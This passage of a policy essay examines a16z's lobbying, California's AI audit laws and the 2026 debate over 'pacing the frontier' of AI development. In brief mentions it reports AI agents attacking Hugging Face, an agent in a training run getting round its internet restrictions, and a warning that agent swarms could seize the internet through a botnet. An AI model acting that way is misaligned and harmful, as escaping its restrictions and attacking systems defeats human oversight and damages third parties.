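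Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won, including Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will now join the House of Representatives. Public opinion had turned against the industry during the year, and by election day two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), but Democrats won control of the House. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

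### The laboratories and California's audit laws

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that set standards for people who audit AI systems. SB 813 provides for a commission to write the standards and a way to certify especially qualified auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), neither law requires developers to be audited, though an audit may help a company defend itself in court.

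OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Supporting the bills was easy because they require nothing of OpenAI. Its position on Illinois's SB 315 is more significant because that bill makes frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue pay for an independent audit every year. Both OpenAI and Anthropic backed it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had gone further in June, arguing that governments should be able to block the release of models that fail safety tests, as they can ground an unsafe aircraft.

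a16z doesn't appear to have taken a public position on SB 813 or AB 1405. The committee's analysis of SB 813 in July lists neither a16z nor the laboratories among its supporters or opponents. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill, and so did the Business Software Alliance by the time Newsom signed it. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted changes.

The silence is interesting because SB 813 addresses one of Ramaswamy's complaints from 2024, that audits were burdensome without standard ways to measure AI safety. TechNet and the Chamber made the same complaint about AB 1405 in 2025, writing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards. When legislators proposed a commission to write standards, TechNet objected that California's would add to a patchwork, and the Chamber doubted that seven commissioners could know enough. Both points are reasonable,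 and the Chamber's led the committee to suggest changes. But opposing the body that would write standards, after complaining that there were none, raises the suspicion that no version would be acceptable.

a16z may have judged that a voluntary scheme was not worth a fight. It may have more to say if the scheme grows. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an order that brought some of their deadlines forward and raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies. It also mentioned a government-verified "kill switch", an idea that a16z had fought in SB 1047.

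### Principle, bargaining or money?

There are three obvious explanations for a16z's conduct, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What a16z should do | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses on principle to let anyone slow AI | Oppose every rule that adds cost or delay, whoever pays | Proposed several rules; resisted state limits on development even after amendments |
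| It lobbies like any other industry and uses moral language to bargain | Make extreme accusations, then settle | Traded rules for preemption; left the accusation of murder out |
| It protects its investments | Seek rules that spare start-ups and shift costs to others | Asked for exemptions, public computing power and no new liability for developers |

a16z's record doesn't fit well with a principled refusal, at least if the principle is the one in the manifesto. If its main concern were patients who die waiting for AI, its proposals should deal with medicine. The roadmap contains nothing about faster approval of medical AI, and the old rules it singles out for slowing the use of AI are the ones banks must follow when they check their models. a16z also asks that start-ups and consumers not have to pay for the energy needs of "hyperscalers", the giant companies that build the largest data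 centres. That request is fair, but it could make training the most powerful models slightly more expensive, so someone who thought that any deceleration causes deaths would hesitate to make it.

The firm's one fixed position is that states should not regulate how developers build models. Andreessen takes a similar position on cryptocurrency. In August 2026 he defended the CLARITY Act, a bill that included a compromise with the banks over interest payments. But he called a proposal to make developers liable for what other people do with their code a "kill shot to the industry", as Asianet Newsable's *a16z’s Marc Andreessen Calls Proposed Developer Liability Rule In The CLARITY Act* reports. No patients' lives are at stake in cryptocurrency, so his wish to protect people who write software evidently doesn't depend on the deaths that AI might prevent.

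The lobbying explanation fits how a16z bargained. The firm attacked compulsory disclosure, then proposed a version of it when it needed votes for preemption. The explanation is wrong about the moral language, though, because a16z left the murder claim out of its letter to Wiener and its offer to Congress, where it talked about competition, jobs, China and the Constitution. Andreessen may still believe the claim, since accusing senators of murder would not win them over. But in negotiations with legislators, a16z does not treat every delay as killing.

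Financial interest explains most of the details. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that a16z wants the government to leave cryptocurrency and AI alone because it has invested in both. The firm's requests for cheap computing power, public data and exemptions for weaker models would all help the companies it has invested in. Financial interest can even explain its support for some safety rules. a16z says its funds last 10 to 20 years, and an investor with that horizon loses money if a scandal turns the public against AI.

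But self-interest could explain almost any position. a16z owned part of OpenAI as well as of smaller companies, so if it had supported SB 1047, critics could have said that it was protecting OpenAI from competition. OpenAI and Anthropic face the same suspicion because they can afford auditors more easily than a new rival can, and a16z has warned for years that big companies use licensing rules to keep others out. A company's interest also doesn't reliably predict what its leaders do. OpenAI's support for audits conflicts with its president's gifts to Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million that he had planned to give the network in September 2026.

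An investor's financial interest and beliefs can also favor the same policies. Andreessen invested in AI partly because he expects it to do enormous good, and an investor who feared it would probably have bought something else. We can't tell from his donations whether he was acting on interest or belief. The record to November 2026 contains no plain case of a16z opposing a rule that protected its own companies or supporting one that slowed them down, which would help distinguish the two.

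An investor's motive doesn't settle whether its argument is sound. a16z had a financial reason to complain that SB 1047 could burden people who merely adapted someone else's model, but the complaint was reasonable, and Wiener changed the bill.

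## How did accelerationists respond when AI companies called for slowing down in 2026?

Accelerationists had spent three years defending AI companies against outsiders who wanted to slow them down. In 2026 the companies' own employees asked for a way to slow down, and several chief executives soon agreed. The manifesto condemns "any deceleration", so anyone who applied it strictly would have to accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of the same crime as a regulator who slowed AI.

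### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

At the end of July, employees of the leading AI companies and some outside experts published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning research that AI systems do to build their successors. The Noahpinion guest post *should we pace ai self improvement* breaks their reasoning into three claims: the companies are close to fully automating this research, doing so would be dangerous, and an option to slow down is a good answer to the danger. The official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts both posted in support.

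The signatories wanted the ability to slow development later, not a pause, as Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car. But in August Senator Bernie Sanders told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development, and said the Senate would act if they didn't.

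According to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, OpenAI stopped much of its development work for two weeks that month, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

In "We Must Pace the Frontier," published on 12 September, Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a somewhat more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he proposed placing outside evaluators with employee-level access in every frontier laboratory. He also wanted an antitrust waiver so that laboratories in democratic countries could agree to limit their speed, and he proposed possible agreements with China ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

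Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also expressed support. Altman then wrote, in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, "when we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'". He thought progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be, because testing and monitoring cost a lot.

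President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the slowdown plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips AI companies use, told a conference in San Francisco to "run as fast as you can".

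OpenAI paused again later in September, after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The promises don't require any company to develop AI more slowly, which may be why Nvidia could sign two weeks after Huang's speech.

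Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped for long. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #194* and *AI #196*, by the end of November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released a new version of Astra.

### David Sacks tells the companies to go ahead

The most detailed hostile reply came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks shares the accelerationists' dislike of AI regulation, but he argues from business and law and says little about thermodynamics.

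In a post on 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". He wrote that their two companies were the frontier, so they could slow it down whenever they liked. He added that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, "I support your decision to be responsible." By the manifesto's reasoning, the same decision would cause preventable deaths.

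Sacks's approval was partly a dare. He added that if the companies didn't slow down, everyone would know that they had been angling for favourable regulation or running an election-season "psyop". Approving a slowdown is easy if you doubt it will happen, but OpenAI had already stopped for two weeks in August, so it was a real possibility. Sacks also argued that giving up some raw power for reliability was good business, because customers want models that behave predictably, and that a slowdown would leave time for a better discussion of regulation.

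He rejected nearly everything else Amodei wanted. He thought an antitrust waiver would let the two companies form a "cartel". He opposed government approval of new models because a company that sells a dangerous product can already face ruinous lawsuits. He also denied that METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. He objected to letting such evaluators police smaller companies. Choosing other evaluators, or exempting companies that are far from the frontier, could address the last complaint.

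In an interview described in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Europe is about to test his preferred remedy, product liability. The European Union's strict product liability rules start on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under these rules, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The rules may make companies more careful about what they sell, but they would probably do less to prevent accidents in testing, such as the Hugging Face attack.

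### Can two rivals slow down on their own?

Sacks's advice assumes that the leading companies are free to slow down. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that they may not feel free because each week that one company waits, a rival can release a better model and win its customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

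Even if Anthropic and OpenAI lead everyone else, they still compete with each other. Sacks seems to have noticed this, because he told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But antitrust law usually forbids two dominant companies from agreeing to hold back their products, so he can't easily recommend such an agreement while refusing any legal protection for it.

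Altman thought that the companies could begin without an antitrust waiver. They probably could hire evaluators or test a model before more training, since each company can do these things alone. A shared speed limit would be harder without a waiver. Samuel Hammond, an economist who has worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, suggested using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision with some protection from antitrust suits. In a post that Mowshowitz reprints, he proposed that companies use it to share safety practices, pay for independent testing and coordinate delays. This would be narrower than a general waiver, but someone would still have to ensure that the companies delayed only dangerous work and did not fix prices.

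Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, while Verdon expects secret cheating if it does. The New Indian Express gives a good reason to worry about cheating. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because they couldn't reliably detect those from a distance. AI training poses a similar problem, because a data centre training a more powerful AI looks, from outside, much like one answering users' questions.

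In November, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI suggested a way to measure the speed of AI progress. It published figures on how the *perplexity* of its models had fallen and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. If companies tested their models on the same text, an agreement could limit how fast perplexity fell.

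But perplexity describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Hammond attributes most of the recent gains to later stages, in which models practise long tasks. A company could therefore keep its models' perplexity steady while its agents became much more capable. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who took part in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred talking about pacing to talking about a pause.

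### Market power and sales talk

Many critics thought that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. Investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing crash, said that competition was "coming up fast" and that a slowdown would help the companies already in front. He also suspected that talk of dangerous AI was useful hype before the companies went public. ynet's account of similar suspicions outside the government mentions Joe Lonsdale, who had publicised Verdon's ideas. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) also suggested a commercial explanation, writing that spending billions on a race for the biggest models might not be the best sales pitch.

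Burry and Sacks disagree about the market. If competitors are catching up, as Burry says, the leaders would gain from holding them back. If Anthropic and OpenAI are pulling away, as Sacks says they have claimed, they have less need for a cartel, and a slowdown would give up part of their lead. Burry and Sacks can both be right that a company has selfish reasons for its proposals, but not about what those reasons are.

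The charge of hype is also stronger against Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, than against OpenAI. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because the timing would be unwise, and that staying private let it make decisions that might not serve its shareholders. In late October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz describes it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. He thought this reflected badly on Anthropic, but it suggests that the company was trying to limit its own obligations, not seeking severe rules to shut out rivals, as Sacks had alleged.

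PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) argued against Amodei's plan partly by reviving a story from Andreessen, who took no part in the dispute. Andreessen had said that Biden officials wanted two or three large companies to run AI under government control. The columnist saw Amodei's plan as the same scheme, now coming from the companies. The story is relevant to an approval regime or a waiver that favours a few firms, but not to a laboratory that stops its own training for two weeks, since that gives every competitor a chance to catch up.

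### Which kind of slowdown did they oppose?

The people arguing in September were mostly executives, officials and investors who didn't call themselves effective altruists or accelerationists, although Brühl presented the quarrel as one between those two groups. Separating a company's own decision to slow down from joint and government limits makes their positions easier to compare.

| Person | A company slows itself | Companies agree on limits | Government sets rules |
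|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Supports it | Supports it, with an antitrust waiver | Supports rules that keep AI's abilities in balance with safety |
| Altman | Supports it | Wants shared standards, without waiting for a waiver | Welcomes a single federal framework |
| Sacks | "Go ahead" | Opposes a waiver | Prefers product liability |

The evidence of opposition is much clearer for government limits, and for agreements that need the government's permission, than for a company's own pause. Sacks approved of a company pausing on its own and opposed the other two in the same post. Nadella, whose company has a large stake in rapid AI progress, supported "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a handful of companies to control the result.

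Huang and Trump are the exceptions. Huang argued against any slowdown, including a voluntary one. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". His reason was the race with China, so he would presumably object to a voluntary slowdown that let China catch up. Neither claimed that a slowdown was wrong because patients would die.

The accord was closer to Sacks's position than to Amodei's, because the companies' promises were voluntary and the government gained no power to block a model. An accelerationist who objects mainly to compulsion could accept it, but that wouldn't show that the same person would support a real slowdown, because none of the promises requires one.

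### Did anyone call the companies murderers?

Amodei was the most obvious target for the murder claim. At the start of the essay, he wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years" (quoted by Reece, 2026, in *Pacing the frontier*), and he then asked the industry to slow down. Someone who believed both his forecast and the manifesto would conclude that he was knowingly condemning millions of people to death.

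No prominent accelerationist seems to have accused Amodei or Altman of a moral crime for calling for a slowdown. The reported complaints were about cartels, panic, hype, a hoax and losing to China. Participants in a ChinaTalk discussion did consider what an eighteen-month pause would mean for cancer cures, and also for "vibe-coding projects", software that amateurs make by describing it to an AI. The worked example used earlier would put the loss over eighteen months at about 236,000 lives, or about 3.5 million with Amodei's older forecast that cancer deaths might fall by 95%. Those estimates would have made a better argument against him than the complaint about a hoax.

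His critics may have avoided the argument because they didn't believe his forecast or doubted that the companies would slow down. Some probably never held the murder claim, and others could hold the narrower version that applies only to people who use force. So their restraint doesn't show that adherents have abandoned the claim.

It is also hard to tell what Andreessen, Verdon and Tan thought of the September proposals, because reporters concentrated on officials and the heads of large companies. Andreessen can make his views known without press coverage. Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile, cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials call his firm first when they plan anything involving AI. The White House denied the report. He also sits on the science council that Sacks chairs.

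The same profile reports that in May, before the dispute, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the industry was terrible at selling AI, and Rogan invited him to sell it himself. Andreessen stammered for about half a minute, then compared AI to alchemy that turns sand into thought. He gave no example of anyone it would help. Someone who thinks constantly about patients waiting for cures would probably have mentioned them, though a clumsy answer in a long conversation is weak evidence of what he believes.

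Verdon's most recent long interview also came before Amodei's essay. His prediction of secret cheating is an objection to treaties, so it doesn't show what he thinks of a laboratory pausing on its own.

### Could a slower pace be faster?

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), published ten days after Amodei's essay, the writer Venkatesh Rao offered accelerationists a reason to support pacing without giving up their goal. He wrote, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a saying popular among soldiers, who learn that someone who reloads in a panic is likely to fumble and take longer.

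For AI the corresponding claim is that careless development leads to accidents, and that accidents bring work to a halt. A simple model shows what would have to be true. Let v be a laboratory's speed while it is working, a the number of serious accidents per year of work, and H the length of the stoppage after each one, in years. Its average speed is

v / (1 + a × H)

Suppose a laboratory working at full speed has two accidents per year of work, and each stops it for three months. It loses half a year for every year it works, so it averages 67% of its top speed. A careful laboratory that works 20% more slowly but has only one such accident every two years of work averages 71% of that same top speed, so it makes faster progress overall.

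The result depends on how long the stoppages last. If each one takes two weeks, as OpenAI's did in August, the reckless laboratory averages 93% and the careful one 78%. With these accident rates, the careful laboratory averages more only if each stoppage lasts longer than about nine and a half weeks. So the companies' pauses in 2026 were probably too short to prove the saying right, at least if speed is all that matters.

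A worse accident could change this. Sanders was already demanding a pause after the Hugging Face attack, and if a hospital system failed or a bank collapsed, voters might want a pause that lasted for years. AI could then stall for as long as nuclear power did.

If the argument works, the murder claim also doesn't apply to a slowdown that prevents a longer stoppage. In the formula for lives lost, t is the number of years AI is delayed. Such a slowdown would make t negative, and patients would get their treatments sooner. Anyone who still condemned it would be objecting to it because it looked slow.

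A company's caution doesn't protect it from another company's accident. If a reckless laboratory causes a disaster, a government may shut down the whole industry, and the careful company would lose time to the shutdown as well as to its own caution. So the argument gives a single company only a limited reason to slow down, and gives the industry a stronger reason to adopt common rules. This is awkward for accelerationists who would accept a single company slowing down but oppose common rules.

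No leading accelerationist appears to have answered Rao in public. Those who expect steady competition to produce reliable products could argue, as Sacks did, that the companies already have enough reason to be careful. They would then have to explain why competition did not prevent that summer's accidents.

### Supporters of speed who signed

Some people who backed pacing had a record of arguing for faster AI. Dean Ball had opposed SB 1047 and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He was never a leading adherent of e/acc, but he shared its suspicion of broad AI laws. He signed the July letter and explained that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown "to a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today's rate". He was still optimistic, and thought AI would go extraordinarily well if people took moderate care.

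Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, as he reminded people in September, so his agreement with Amodei was less of a change in his views than it looked.

How much change people expect may explain their positions better than the labels do. Mowshowitz thinks that most sincere disagreement about AI policy comes from different expectations about speed. He writes that the letter's opponents want progress that would be extremely fast by historical standards, and that most signatories want progress at least that fast but fear something far faster. Hammond wrote that once AI research is fully automated, a leap that used to take three to six months could happen every day. If so, Ball could favour a slowdown and still want faster progress than some of the people who called him too cautious.

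Some effective accelerationists might welcome the faster future, since the Notes value growth in intelligence and energy use. Philip Trammell, a Stanford economist, objected to that future in August, warning that a swarm of self-replicating machines could burn all the energy in the universe merely to spread. The economist Robin Hanson replied that many people "really don't like worlds of Darwinian selection". Hanson was right about that, but his reply doesn't answer Trammell's complaint that such a world would be bad for everyone in it.

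In November the argument returned to whether an intelligence explosion was coming. METR reported, partly from Anthropic's private data, that AI was probably responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Several forecasters brought their predictions forward. The economist Noah Smith remained doubtful. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he set out the case against one: AI still automated only short pieces of research, each improvement needed more money and computing power than the last, and some analysts saw no acceleration.

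Accelerationists who doubt that AI will advance in sudden leaps have less to fear from pacing than they may think. A limit only on sudden leaps, set well above the present rate of progress, would never take effect if progress stayed gradual. They could still object that legislators would set the limit too low or tighten it later, and that companies would pay for audits even if no leap came.
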